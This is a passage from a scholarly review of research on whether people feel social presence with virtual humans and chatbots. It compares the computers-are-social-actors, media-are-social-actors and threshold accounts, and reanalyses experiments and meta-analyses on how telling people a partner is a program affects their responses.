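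*One size fits all?* (2026) adapted a test of everyday considerateness and found that people did not treat robots as considerately as they treat other people. It presents this, together with Heyselaar's result, as evidence against CASA. But the robot study compared how people treat machines and humans, while Heyselaar asked whether people are at all polite to something they know is a machine. People could be far less considerate to a robot than to a person and still be more considerate to it than to an ordinary object.

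A direct replication with a language model would be easy to design. The model would tutor people who know it is an AI, praise its own teaching, and then ask them for a rating. A second group would get the same tutoring but rate the model on paper, after reading that it would not see their ratings. If the first group's ratings were no more favorable, Heyselaar's conclusion would extend to language models, which should be the strongest case for CASA.

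### Cues that work by habit and cues that invite pretending

The early theory held that a machine needs "enough" social cues to trigger a script, but it didn't define "enough". Lombard, who had co-written the 1997 definition of presence, tried to fill this gap with Kun Xu in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (2021). In their account, called "media are social actors", they rank cues by strength and propose that it matters more than the number of cues. A primary cue, such as a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice, or a human or animal shape, is enough by itself to make people sense that the medium is a social actor. Secondary cues, which include language, movement and a mechanical voice, are neither sufficient nor necessary. A water bottle labeled "drink me" may seem slightly more social than one labeled "drink it", but few people will start talking to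 it.

Lombard and Xu also brought back anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to things, as an explanation. Nass and Moon had rejected it because they took it to mean sincerely believing that the object has those characteristics, which experienced computer users did not. Lombard and Xu argue that anthropomorphism can be mindless, when strong cues trigger it spontaneously, or mindful, when a person deliberately supplies the human characteristics an object lacks. Their examples of the mindful form are children who imagine their toys talking to each other and drivers who name their cars.

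Those examples show that "mindful" covers both people who believe and people who play along, and disclosure should affect them differently. It could change the mind of someone who sincerely thinks that a chatbot is human. Telling a driver who calls her car Doris that it is a car would have no effect, because she already knows. Judging by his remark, P4 is more like the driver. If many chatbot users are like him, they could still feel a social presence after disclosure because they are knowingly playing along.

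Some evidence suggests that people remain aware they are dealing with a machine while they respond to it. Lombard and Xu cite an experiment by Fischer and colleagues in which some participants laughed when a robot greeted them, apparently because they found it odd. In another experiment, by Mou and Xu, people displayed different personalities to chatbots and to humans.

A text chatbot is hard to place on this scheme because its cues are weak but its responsiveness is strong. It has no face, voice or body, and its main cue, language, is secondary. Lombard and Xu expect weaker cues to go with mindful responses. But they also write that the ability to respond or interact should be enough by itself to trigger social perception. They count a chatbot's timing, and whether its messages follow from the user's, as part of that ability, and language models are very good at making one message follow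 from another. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) gives more weight to responsiveness, arguing that a model that mirrors a user's language produces closeness and trust even with no mental states behind the words.

Lombard and Xu's account includes disclosure. They list how much accurate information people have about the technology as one feature of a situation that may affect presence, along with the number of people in the room and the time of day. None of their nine propositions specifies whether this information increases or decreases presence, or by how much.

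The account also risks fitting any evidence. Lombard and Xu argue that treating machines differently from humans does not refute it, because people also treat children, strangers and friends differently from one another. They count the revulsion some people feel at an almost-human robot as a sign of strong presence. If politeness, coolness and revulsion are all social responses, it is hard to imagine a response that is not social.

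Its comparative claims are easier to test. If primary cues are stronger, giving a human voice to a chatbot that people have been told is a machine should raise social presence more than making its wording friendlier. Reeves and Nass's experiment with recorded speech is weak evidence against this prediction, since a human voice produced no more politeness than plain text.

### The threshold model

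In 2002, Jim Blascovich and colleagues developed a rival account for virtual reality that gives the user's belief a direct role. In their threshold model, a partner influences a person socially only when its behaviour is realistic enough, and how realistic it must be depends on perceived agency, meaning whether the person believes a human controls it. Von der Pütten and colleagues summarise the model as holding that a real person behind an avatar always has high influence, while a program's influence depends on the realism of its behaviour. A crude stick figure can make you sit up straight if you believe your manager is moving it, but if you believe it is a program, it must behave more realistically to have the same effect.

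The required realism also depends on the kind of response. Automatic responses, such as flinching when a figure lunges, happen before a person considers what they know, while deliberate responses, such as deciding to take someone's advice, draw on that knowledge. The model therefore has a low realism threshold for automatic responses, and perceived agency changes it only a little. For deliberate responses, the model requires a figure known to be a program to be far more realistic than one known to be a person.

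In an invented example, realism, *R*, is scored from 0 to 10, and social influence occurs when *R* ≥ *T*, where *T* is the threshold.

| Response | *T* if the user believes it is a person | *T* if the user believes it is a program |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 1 | 3 |
| Deliberate | 1 | 8 |

A chatbot with a realism of 6 exceeds both thresholds for automatic responses, so telling users that it is a program does not change those responses. For deliberate responses, the threshold is 1 if users think the chatbot is a person and 8 if they know it is a program, so disclosure prevents them. At a realism of 9, the chatbot exceeds every threshold, and disclosure has no effect on either kind of response. The model thus predicts that disclosure matters only at middling levels of realism, over a wide range for deliberate responses and a narrow one for automatic responses.

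The original politeness result is puzzling on this model. The tutor showed only text, and participants had to work through 22 adjectives, which looks like a deliberate response to a known program with very little realism. The model would therefore predict no politeness. Heyselaar found none, but Reeves and Nass found that participants were polite. A defender of the model could reply that politeness is so practised that it is automatic even on a questionnaire. That may be right, but then researchers need to classify responses before they see the results. Otherwise they could label any response "automatic" after finding that it persists when people know they are dealing with a machine.

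Realism raises a similar problem. In virtual reality it includes whether a figure looks at the user and nods at the right moments. In a text chat it would have to mean relevance, timing and tone, and the threshold model does not specify how good these must be to score a 6 or an 8. Language models do far better on all three than the scripted systems of 2002, so the threshold model implies that disclosure should matter less as chatbots improve. If an experiment with a very good chatbot found no effect of belief, the result would fit both the threshold model and CASA.

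In a later version of the model, the relevant belief is about the partner's mind. Blascovich and Beall (2010), in *Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing*, build this version on theory of mind, here meaning the mental life that a user attributes to the partner, together with communicative realism and the level of the behavioural response. With the scripted figures of the time, believing that a program was in control was nearly the same as believing that there was no mind. But a user may fully accept that ChatGPT is a program and still think that it understands her to some extent. If the threshold depends on the mind she attributes to it, a notice that reads "this is an AI" may hardly change the threshold, whereas an explanation of how ChatGPT produces words might.

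### One chatbot under the three accounts

In this version of the example, the woman who dreads her sister's move to Lisbon sees a line above the chat that reads "You are talking to an AI". The chatbot gives its warmer reply, which begins "That sounds hard" and asks what she is dreading. After ten more minutes of conversation, it suggests that she phone her sister tonight and asks her how helpful it has been.

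According to the mindlessness account, the chatbot's sympathetic reply triggers the script the user follows when talking to someone who listens. She answers its question as she would answer a person's, and she rates the chatbot more kindly in the chat than she would on a separate form. The notice that it is a machine affects her only while she is thinking about it. These responses are separate from feeling that she has company. She might deny that feeling, as the participants in the politeness experiment probably would have, but under this account, her denial would be uninformative.

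Lombard and Xu's account predicts more firmly that she will feel some presence, because it treats responsiveness as enough to produce it. The account leaves open whether she feels it without meaning to or lets herself feel it. If she lets herself feel it, she could read the notice, agree with it, and carry on as before.

Under the threshold model, her quick reactions, such as brief relief at "That sounds hard", should be much the same as if she thought a counsellor were typing. Her decision to phone her sister is deliberate, so the suggestion to do so should influence her less if she knows it comes from a program, unless the program's replies have been realistic enough to meet the higher threshold for deliberate responses. The model is about influence, so using it to predict a feeling of presence also means assuming that the feeling rises and falls with influence.

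| Account | Felt presence after disclosure | Behaviour after disclosure | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers are social actors | No firm prediction, since users may deny a response they show | Social, with at most a brief dip while the user thinks about the notice | Users who know it is an AI are lastingly less polite or open, although the replies are the same |
| Media are social actors | Some, because the chatbot responds to her, and more with a human voice | Social, whether from habit or from playing along | A human voice adds no more than friendlier wording |
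| Threshold model | Lower than with a supposed person, unless the replies are very realistic (by extension from influence) | Automatic reactions nearly unchanged, deliberate ones weaker unless the replies are very realistic | Belief matters as much with very realistic replies as with middling ones |

Removing the notice would not help decide between CASA and the threshold model, because the woman knows what she opened either way. To separate them, an experimenter has to make some people believe that a person is typing and also vary how humanlike the partner's behaviour is. CASA predicts that more humanlike behaviour will strengthen the response equally in both groups. The threshold model predicts that believing in a person will matter when the behaviour is only moderately humanlike, and less as it improves. The 2010 experiment by von der Pütten and colleagues varied both, so it is one of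 the few early studies that could distinguish the two accounts.

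## Experiments that introduced the same virtual human as a person or as a program

In the 2000s and 2010s, several laboratories tested how people responded to virtual humans labeled as human or AI. Most of the characters could not understand what participants said, so the results describe responses to the systems of that time.

### Five sentences and a nod

For the 2010 experiment, von der Pütten and colleagues recruited 83 adults from the Los Angeles area through Craigslist and paid them $20 each. Participants sat facing a female character on a 30-inch screen. The character could say only five sentences, which a woman had recorded in advance. It said it was ready, asked about their most special experience of the previous day, the characteristics they were proudest of, and the biggest disappointment of their life, and then thanked them.

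The experimenter told 42 participants that the character would copy the head and body movements of another participant in another room. The experimenter said this person would also see them as an animated character, would ask three set questions, and was not allowed to answer questions. To support the story, the experimenter left for a minute, supposedly to check that the other participant was ready. The experimenter told the remaining 41 that the character "looks and behaves like a human, but is in fact a software program", and that it could see their movements through a camera and hear them through a microphone.

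These instructions made the two partners sound more alike than the words "person" and "program" suggest. The supposed person could only ask set questions and listen, while the supposed program could see, hear and behave like a human. A bigger contrast, such as a person free to chat and a program that plays recordings, might have produced a bigger effect.

The researchers also varied the character's behaviour, which gave four groups of 20 to 22 people. For about half of the participants, the character breathed, blinked, shifted its posture and stared at them. For the rest, it also nodded. Software tracked the speaker's head movements and the pitch and loudness of their voice, and produced quick double nods while they talked. When they finished an answer, the experimenter triggered a slower single nod by hand. The experimenter also triggered each of the five sentences, so the people who thought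 the character was a program were responding in part to a person's timing.

Belief had one significant effect. Participants who thought they had talked to a program reported stronger feelings such as fear and shame afterwards (*d* = 0.51). The researchers found no significant effect of belief on social presence, rapport, impressions of the character, how much people said or how much they revealed.

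Nodding had three significant effects. People spoke an average of 226 words to the nodding character and 119 to the staring one. They reported more mutual awareness, a part of social presence that covers whether each partner notices the other. They also thought the nodding character was weaker and more naive. Von der Pütten and colleagues suggest this may be because it nodded at everything people said. But people did not list more characteristics they were proud of, or describe more intimate disappointments, when the character nodded. The standard deviation of the word count with nodding was 221, almost as large as the average, so a few very long answers probably pulled the average up.

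### What 83 participants could show

Von der Pütten and colleagues concluded that their results fitted the mindlessness account better than the threshold model. They acknowledged that their experiment could not technically verify an account that predicts no difference. But *Who's there?*, a conference paper by von der Pütten, Krämer and Gratch on the same 83 people, concluded more boldly that agents and avatars "equally elicit feelings of presence".

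Whether the data support "equally" depends on the experiment's statistical power, the probability that it will find a significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. With a significance level of 5% and groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the smallest difference that meets this aim is approximately:

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

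With groups of 41 and 42, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.6 standard deviations at the 5% significance level. That figure is 2.80 × 0.22, where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power, and 0.22 is the standard error of the difference in standard deviations. On the experiment's five-item social presence scale, which ran from 1 to 7 and had a standard deviation of 1.33, this is about 0.8 points.

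The experiment had about a 95% chance of detecting a large effect of belief (0.8 standard deviations), about a 43% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4, and about a 15% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. The null result is therefore good evidence against a large effect but very weak evidence against a small one.

The experiment could not have shown that the two belief groups' ratings were equal either. Even if their averages had been identical, the 90% confidence interval would have run from about −0.37 to 0.37 standard deviations, so the experiment would have failed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2.

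The threshold model was even harder to test. It predicts that people who face a staring character and know it is a program will respond less than the other three groups, who either see more realistic behaviour or believe they are dealing with a person. Researchers look for this pattern with an interaction test, which checks whether the effect of belief depends on the character's behaviour. Here the test had 80% power only if the group expected to respond less scored about 1.2 standard deviations below the others.

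A defender of the threshold model could also say that a few nods are not very realistic, so the program fell short of the threshold in both versions. Von der Pütten and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that, if it were true, people who believed they were interacting with a person should have responded more strongly overall, which they did not. This is evidence against a threshold with large effects, which the experiment would probably have detected, but it does not rule out one with modest effects.

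The result for feelings of fear and shame could easily be a false positive, because the researchers tested the effect of belief on 20 measures, and at the 5% level 20 tests produce one false positive on average. A common safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each result would need a *p*-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real effect) below 0.0025. The belief effect, at 0.022, does not meet this standard, and neither do the nodding effects, at 0.008, 0.018 and 0.035.

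Finding three effects of nodding and one of belief does not show that behaviour mattered more, either. The nodding effects were about 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, hardly bigger than the belief effect. Nodding also made no significant difference to five of the six measures of social presence, including the five-item scale.

In *Who's there?*, von der Pütten, Krämer and Gratch also conclude that a virtual agent can elicit social presence, partly because participants' average ratings for attention (4.78) and mutual understanding (4.39) were above the midpoint of 4. But one of the attention items was "I paid close attention to the other individual", and people paid to answer questions may agree with that whether a person or a program is asking. The average on the five-item scale was 3.79. These averages combine both belief groups, so they do not show how much presence the informed participants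 felt.

### Why a similar experiment found more presence with a person

Two years later, much the same team asked 90 other people from the Los Angeles area the same three questions. *Does Humanity Matter?* (Appel, von der Pütten and colleagues, 2012) compared the nodding character with a text window. Participants in the text groups read the questions on the screen and answered aloud. In each version, the experimenter told some participants that they were talking to a computer running an artificial intelligence program, and others that they were talking to another participant in the next room.

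On the five-item scale, participants who believed the virtual human was a person averaged 4.18, and those who believed it was a program averaged 3.24. The difference is 0.95 points before rounding, or a *d* of about 0.68. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.5 points. Belief had no significant effect on the other 19 measures, but the social presence result (*p* = 0.001) meets the Bonferroni standard, which no result from 2010 does.

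| | Von der Pütten and colleagues | Appel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 83 | 90 |
| How the supposed person would see the participant | As an animated character | On live video |
| What varied besides belief | Whether the character nodded | Whether participants met the character or a text window |
| Support for the "person" story | The experimenter left to check on the other participant | In the text version, a messenger window, pauses of 15 to 30 seconds and a "typing" message |
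| Effect of belief on the five-item scale | Not significant | 0.95 points higher with a supposed person |

The two results may not conflict. If the true effect of belief is 0.4 standard deviations, there was roughly an even chance that exactly one of the two experiments would produce a statistically significant result. That experiment would tend to overestimate the effect, because only a fairly large observed difference is significant in samples this small.

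The experiments also differed in what the supposed person could see of the participant. In 2012, participants who believed a stranger was listening next door also believed that this stranger was watching their face on live video while they described the biggest disappointment of their life. In 2010, the stranger would have seen only an animated figure. Being visible to someone could strengthen the feeling of being with them.

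Another difficulty is that the two text groups differed in more than what they believed. The "person" group saw what looked like a real messenger program, with a send button and a notice that the other participant was typing, while the "program" group saw a plain text window. The pauses and the notice may have made the story more believable, or may have been social cues themselves. Appel and colleagues found no sign that belief mattered more in text than with the character. But each version had so few people that the study could have missed a sizeable difference, so the text groups may have contributed most of the effect.

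Appel and colleagues had doubts about the questionnaire. One item asked whether the person seemed "sentient, conscious, and alive", and another whether participants perceived the person as only a computerised image. Participants may have based their answers to such items on what the experimenter had told them. If this shifted the answers to two of the five items by two points each, the average would change by 0.8 points, most of the difference Appel and colleagues found.

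The wording may therefore explain the 2012 effect, but it cannot explain why the experiments differed, because both used the same scale. It also makes the 2010 result more puzzling. A scale with items so close to "Was this a real person?" should pick up a difference in belief even if feelings are identical. It likely did not because many of the 42 participants doubted that the other person was real. The published reports describe no check on whether they believed the story, and about half of the 42 faced a character that never nodded or shook its head, although it was supposedly copying someone's head movements. If a third of the "person" group had assumed that it was a program, a real difference of 0.6 standard deviations would have shrunk to 0.4.

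### Felt presence with other characters

Doubts of this kind were common in an earlier experiment. Nowak (2000), in *The Influence of Anthropomorphism on Mental Models of Agents and Avatars*, told 134 undergraduates that they would get to know a possible partner for an online scavenger hunt with a $100 prize. Some read that the partner was a student at another university, and others that it was a "bot". Every participant heard the partner introduce itself and talk about its internet skills in a recorded female voice. Participants pressed a button when they finished speaking, and the recording then continued regardless of what they had said. The screen showed a humanlike face, an abstract face with little more than eyes and a mouth, or no face.

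Nowak asked participants how involved the partner had seemed in the conversation, which she called perceived copresence. Scores could range from 13 to 65 and averaged 37.4 for the supposed student and 36.5 for the bot, a *d* of 0.09. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from about −0.25 to 0.43. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how they rated their own involvement, their liking for the partner or their satisfaction with it.

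In answers to open questions afterwards, 28 participants, 18 of them in the "student" group, said they doubted that they had been interacting in real time or with a human. When Nowak excluded all 28, the difference in perceived copresence reversed, with the bot slightly ahead, but was still far from significant. The doubts that participants reported therefore do not explain the null result. But people have little reason to feel accompanied by a partner that cannot react to anything, whether they think it is a student or a bot.

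*The Effect of the Agency and Anthropomorphism …* (Nowak and Biocca, 2003) appears to report the same experiment and concludes that people respond socially to both kinds of partner. It agrees with the dissertation about the effect of believing the partner was a person or a program, but contradicts it about the effect of the partner's face. In the dissertation, participants felt more copresence with the humanlike face than with the abstract one. According to the 2003 abstract, they felt more with the abstract face, supposedly because a humanlike face raises expectations that the partner then fails to meet. This contradiction makes the experiment a poor basis for claims about how appearance affects copresence.

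*Virtual Humans and Persuasion* (Guadagno and colleagues, 2007) did find an effect of belief. Like the 2010 experiment, it varied both belief and behavioural realism. According to von der Pütten and colleagues, participants who met a virtual human in immersive virtual reality felt more social presence if they thought a person controlled it, and also if its behaviour was more realistic. Guadagno and colleagues found no interaction between the two factors, so the result supports the general idea that belief matters but not the threshold model's prediction that it matters less with a more realistic character.

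Minder, Fleury and colleagues (2025) reported less copresence with an AI-controlled avatar than with a human-controlled one in collaborative virtual-reality tasks. They attribute this to people's ideas about AI partners. But if a person really controlled one avatar and an AI the other, belief may not have been the only difference.

### Looking, copying and performing

Measuring eye movements avoids the problem of questionnaire wording. In *Human agency beliefs influence behaviour during virtual social interactions* (Caruana, Spirou and Brock, 2017), 48 students played a game with a face on a screen. The face could only move its eyes, which a program controlled in response to where the student was looking. The experimenter told 24 students that a colleague called Alan was controlling the face from the next room, and truthfully told the other 24 that a computer was controlling it.

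The players had to find a burglar hidden in one of six houses. A student who found him was supposed to look back at the face, wait for it to make eye contact, and then look at the burglar's house so that the partner's eyes would follow. For comparison, the students also played rounds without a partner, in which the face kept its eyes closed and they waited for a dot to turn green.

When playing with a partner, students who believed in Alan looked at the burglar for longer before turning back to the face than they did in the solo rounds. Those who knew their partner was a computer showed no such difference. Both groups looked back at the burglar too early, without waiting for eye contact, more often than in the solo rounds, but the increase was much larger in the Alan group. Caruana and colleagues think this group expected their partner to understand a lingering look as a hint, whereas a program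 may react only to the correct signal.

These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the mindlessness account, because belief changed what people did even though the face and its behaviour were identical. Caruana and colleagues did not measure social presence, so the results do not show that the Alan group felt more of it. The groups did not differ significantly in how humanlike the face felt, but with 24 people in each, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. The Alan group rated the partner as more cooperative and the game as more pleasant but less intuitive.

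Believing that their partner is a person may also make people try harder. The Alan group reacted faster to the partner's gaze and, in the solo rounds, to an arrow unrelated to Alan. One participant said they "didn't want to let the other guy down". Okita, Bailenson and Schwartz, in *Learning from Avatars and Agents in Virtual Reality Environments*, gave people a passage about how fever works and concluded that the mere belief in a social interaction improves complex learning. But an audience can also make people do worse. Appel and colleagues describe an experiment by Hoyt and colleagues in which participants performed an unfamiliar task worse in front of two avatars than alone, while two agents had no such effect.

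In an experiment from Nass's own laboratory, Morkes, Kernal and Nass (1999) had participants exchange messages with a partner that either made jokes or did not. Participants responded socially when they thought the partner was a computer, but more strongly when they thought it was a person. The researchers concluded that socialness might be a matter of degree, which is considerably weaker than the claim that people treat computers the same way they treat people.

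The evidence from language is more mixed. People tend to copy their partner's words and sentence structures, and *In dialogue with an avatar* (Heyselaar, Hagoort and Segaert, 2015) summarises an experiment by Bergmann and colleagues on this tendency. When there was no character on the screen, people's choice of words depended on whether they thought a person or a program was answering. When an animated character was visible, people who thought it was a program behaved as they would with a human. This suggests that a body and face can make up for the lack of a person, at least for a habit as automatic as copying words.

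Participants in the experiments by Heyselaar and colleagues always knew that the virtual woman was a program. In the first experiment, 48 Dutch speakers took turns describing pictures with a human and with an expressive version of the virtual woman. They copied the sentence structures of both to a similar extent, although the experiment had only about a 75% chance of detecting a difference of six percentage points. In a second experiment, participants copied less from the virtual woman when she had a flat voice and no facial expressions. They knew that both versions were programs, so different beliefs about who controlled her cannot explain this.

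### When people tell a program more

In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California found that people can be more willing to open up to a character when they think no human is involved. Participants talked to an animated interviewer in a health screening. The interviewer spoke, listened and used body language meant to build rapport. A hidden operator controlled it for some participants, and it was fully automatic for others. Whichever was true, the experimenter told some participants that it was an artificial intelligence and others that it was "like a puppet" for a colleague in another room, who could see and hear them. Both groups were told that the system preserved their anonymity.

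People who believed the interviewer was automatic reported less fear of revealing things about themselves, and less effort to make a good impression, than people who believed the colleague was controlling it. They also found the system easier to use. Whether a person was really in control affected only the ratings of ease of use. In a journal article on what appears to be the same experiment, Lucas and colleagues (2014) reported that people who thought they were talking only to a computer were more open and honest. The researchers attributed this to "the sense that no one is observing or judging", according to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*

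Gratch and colleagues asked participants whom they thought they had been talking to, and excluded those whose answer did not match what the experimenter had told them. This avoids the uncertainty about belief in the 2010 experiment, but it means the two groups were no longer strictly random samples of the same people. Only 154 of the 239 recruits remained in the analysis. Technical failures and operators who had learned what a participant believed account for at most 30 of the 85 exclusions, so at least 55 people must have failed the check. Those who accepted the puppet story may have been more trusting, or more worried about being watched, than those who accepted the computer story.

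If the finding holds, self-disclosure is a poor proxy for social presence. People confided more when they thought no person was there, the opposite of what we would expect if confiding simply reflected a stronger sense of company. They might still have felt that the automatic interviewer was a kind listener, but they apparently did not feel they had to worry about what it thought of them.

In 2010, von der Pütten and colleagues found no difference in self-disclosure, and their "program" group felt more scared and ashamed than their "person" group. That was their only effect of belief, and it may have been a false positive, which could explain part of the disagreement with the 2014 study. The two studies also described the supposed human differently. In 2010 it was another paid participant, who would see only an animated figure. In 2014 it was a member of the research team, who could watch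 participants' faces as they answered questions about their health. People told they are talking to a person can imagine either company or someone judging them, and the thought of being judged may make them feel less alone but also less willing to talk.

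## What pooled studies show about felt presence and about behaviour

Most experiments with virtual humans had too few participants to settle whether believing that a partner is a person raises social presence, but researchers can combine their results. Oh and colleagues did this in their 2018 review by simply counting the outcomes. They found 12 experiments in which participants rated their social presence with a partner they took to be either a person or a program. In six of these, participants reported significantly more presence with the supposed person. The other six found no significant difference.

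This even split is fairly good evidence that believing one's partner is a person increases felt presence. If belief made no difference, only about one experiment in 40 would find significantly more presence with the supposed person by chance. Six such results would imply about 240 experiments, nearly all of them unpublished. A more plausible explanation is a real difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which an experiment the size of von der Pütten and colleagues' would detect a little under half the time.

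Oh and colleagues noticed that four of the five experiments before 2010 found an effect of belief, compared with two of the seven since. They suggest that users have come to expect different things of people and programs, and may doubt the experimenter's story when a character doesn't behave as they expect. That is plausible, but the trend may be due to chance. If the six positive results were spread at random across the 12 experiments, a split at least this uneven would happen about 24% of the time. Three of the five later experiments that found no effect also had fewer than 50 participants. An experiment that divides 48 people evenly between the two beliefs has little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

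Counting results leaves out how large each difference was, but a meta-analysis includes it. Jesse Fox and colleagues published one in 2015 on the social influence of agents and avatars, and Nowak and Fox (2018) summarise its results in *Avatars and Computer-Mediated Communication*. Characters were more persuasive when a person controlled them, and also when participants only believed that a person did. Actual control may matter because people respond more appropriately than programs do, so only the effect of belief is relevant to disclosing that a character is a machine.

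Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, object that Fox and colleagues averaged ratings, emotions, task performance and physiological measures together. Zhou and colleagues found that people were much less generous to machines than to other people but confided in both about equally. Averaging these two results would understate the difference in generosity and overstate the difference in confiding.

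### Two estimates of the gap in presence

In 2023 Anna Felnhofer and five colleagues pooled 20 studies of immersive virtual reality, with 911 participants, and analysed presence separately from other responses. Participants who thought that a person controlled the character reported more social presence, by 0.65 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' *g*, which corrects for small samples). They also evaluated the character more favourably, by 0.30, but did not behave significantly differently towards it. Felnhofer and one of the colleagues, Oswald Kothgassner, had led three of the six experiments in which Oh and colleagues found no effect of belief, so the pooled result went against their earlier findings.

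Zhou and colleagues searched more widely, and their meta-analysis covers 146 studies, published between 2003 and 2024, of people dealing with robots, chatbots and virtual humans as well as with human partners. They included a study only if the machine and the human played the same role and performed equally well, but the two could differ in voice and appearance. Participants felt less social presence with the machine than with the human, by 0.28 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.52). Only nine of the 146 studies contributed to this estimate.

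If presence scores follow a bell curve, the two estimates can be compared as percentiles. By Felnhofer and colleagues' estimate, a participant who feels an average amount of presence for someone dealing with a program would be at the 26th percentile of those who believe their partner is human. By Zhou and colleagues' estimate, the same participant would be at the 39th, with an interval from the 30th to the 48th. If belief made no difference, the participant would be at the 50th.

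On the five-item scale that von der Pütten and colleagues used, the gaps would be about 0.9 and 0.4 points. The two groups overlap a lot in either case. Depending on the gap, between a quarter and two-fifths of people who think they are dealing with a program report more presence than the average person who thinks their partner is human.

Chance may explain some of the disagreement between the two estimates. Felnhofer and colleagues' *p*-value of 0.001 implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.26 to 1.04, which overlaps with Zhou and colleagues' interval. If the two sets of studies are independent, the difference between the estimates is about 1.6 times its standard error, less than the 1.96 needed for significance.

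If the difference is real, the setting could help explain it. In a headset, a life-sized character seems to share the room with the user, so whether a person controls it may matter more there. Felnhofer and colleagues also found a larger gap in presence for neutral tasks than for negative ones, perhaps because unpleasant situations absorb people whoever is in control. In Kothgassner's two experiments, participants played a ball-tossing game in which the other players left some of them out, and participants' beliefs about who was in control had no significant effect on presence.

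Matching is a less convincing explanation. Zhou and colleagues included only studies in which the human and machine partners performed equally well, which could have made their gap smaller. But Felnhofer and colleagues controlled for how each study had manipulated agency, so differences in behaviour are unlikely to account for much of their larger gap. Differences in appearance would have the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues found that people liked machines less than humans by 0.54 when the two looked different, but by a non-significant 0.06 when they looked the same. If presence follows the same pattern, allowing appearances to differ made Zhou and colleagues' estimate too large, and the true gap is even further from 0.65.

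The size of the studies may matter more. The studies in Felnhofer and colleagues' analysis averaged 46 participants. With 23 people in each group, a difference has to be at least about 0.58 to be statistically significant. If researchers and journals tend to publish significant results, the published differences will be too large on average. Zhou and colleagues' studies averaged 164, enough for a difference of about 0.31 to be significant.

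Zhou and colleagues' presence estimate also has weaknesses. They did not test it for publication bias, because they ran that test only where they had at least ten studies. They also warn that the result depends on how they treat non-significant findings for which the original researchers gave too few figures. By their calculation, the data are only 3.5 times as likely if there is a gap in presence as if there is none, compared with about 6,000 times for the drop in generosity.

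About two-thirds of the variation among the presence results reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The gap is therefore probably large in some situations and close to zero in others, so neither average is a good forecast for a particular chatbot. Neither average includes a group given no label, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the word "program" and how much from the word "person".

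### Behaviour that changes and behaviour that doesn't

Felnhofer and colleagues conclude that deliberate social responses, including presence and evaluation, depend on perceived agency, whereas automatic behaviour does not. This conclusion resembles the threshold model and suggests that people who learn their partner is a machine would describe it differently but keep treating it much the same way.

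Zhou and colleagues' estimates do not support this. In the table below, a negative figure means people showed less of the response with a machine than with a human.

| Response | Studies | Difference (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Moral engagement, such as acting fairly or feeling guilt | 8 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
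| Strategic choices in economic games | 13 | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| Behavioural trust, such as relying on the partner when the outcome is uncertain | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Social alignment, such as taking advice or copying movements | 22 | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |
| Self-disclosure | 9 | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |

Some of the studies of prosocial behaviour used the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. People gave less to machines. The average drop in prosocial behaviour was as large as the gap in presence that Felnhofer and colleagues found, so behaviour can change as much as questionnaire answers do.

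Under the deliberate-automatic distinction, it is reasonable to expect knowledge to affect giving money away, which is a deliberate act. But trusting a partner and telling it something personal are usually deliberate too, and neither changed. The evidence for this goes beyond the lack of a significant difference. The 90% intervals, calculated from Zhou and colleagues' figures, run from about −0.14 to 0.10 for behavioural trust and from −0.13 to 0.18 for self-disclosure, so both would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2. The average for self-disclosure could still hide opposite effects in different settings, since Gratch and colleagues found that people were less afraid to open up when they thought no human was involved.

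Beliefs can also affect automatic responses. Nowak and Fox cite experiments in which people had higher physiological arousal, which they don't choose, when they believed they were dealing with another human. The students in Caruana and colleagues' study looked at a burglar for longer when they thought Alan was watching, and they probably didn't plan to.

Whether the partner has anything to gain or lose explains the results in the table better. A program can't spend money, and most people assume that cheating it does no harm, so they have less reason to be generous to it or to feel guilty about cheating it. Relying on a good answer is sensible whoever supplies it. In strategic games, players' own winnings depend on what the partner does next, so they have to take its moves seriously even if they don't care about it. Zhou and colleagues similarly conclude that people value a capable machine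 as much as a human as a means to an end, but less for its own sake.

If this is right, the drop in generosity is weak evidence about social presence. Someone may feel that a chatbot is good company and still see no reason to give it five dollars. An experimenter could test this by telling all participants that their gifts will go to the same charity, and telling half of them that the other player is a program. If that half still gave less, the program's inability to use the money could not be the reason.

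People sometimes show social consideration for a program that cannot benefit from it. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, that used Cyberball, a game in which players throw a virtual ball to one another. When the other players left out an artificial player, participants compensated for the exclusion, as people do for an excluded human. The effect was smaller than the one other researchers have reported for human players.

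Questionnaires might also show differences that behaviour does not because ratings generally shift more than behaviour, whatever the experimenter varies. In 2007 Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen pooled 25 studies of interfaces with animated faces, and compared versions with a face to versions without one. The comparison did not involve users' beliefs about who was in control, yet the effects on questionnaires and interviews were significantly larger than the effects on behaviour such as memory and task performance. If this pattern is general, Felnhofer and colleagues' result need not have anything to do with automatic processing.

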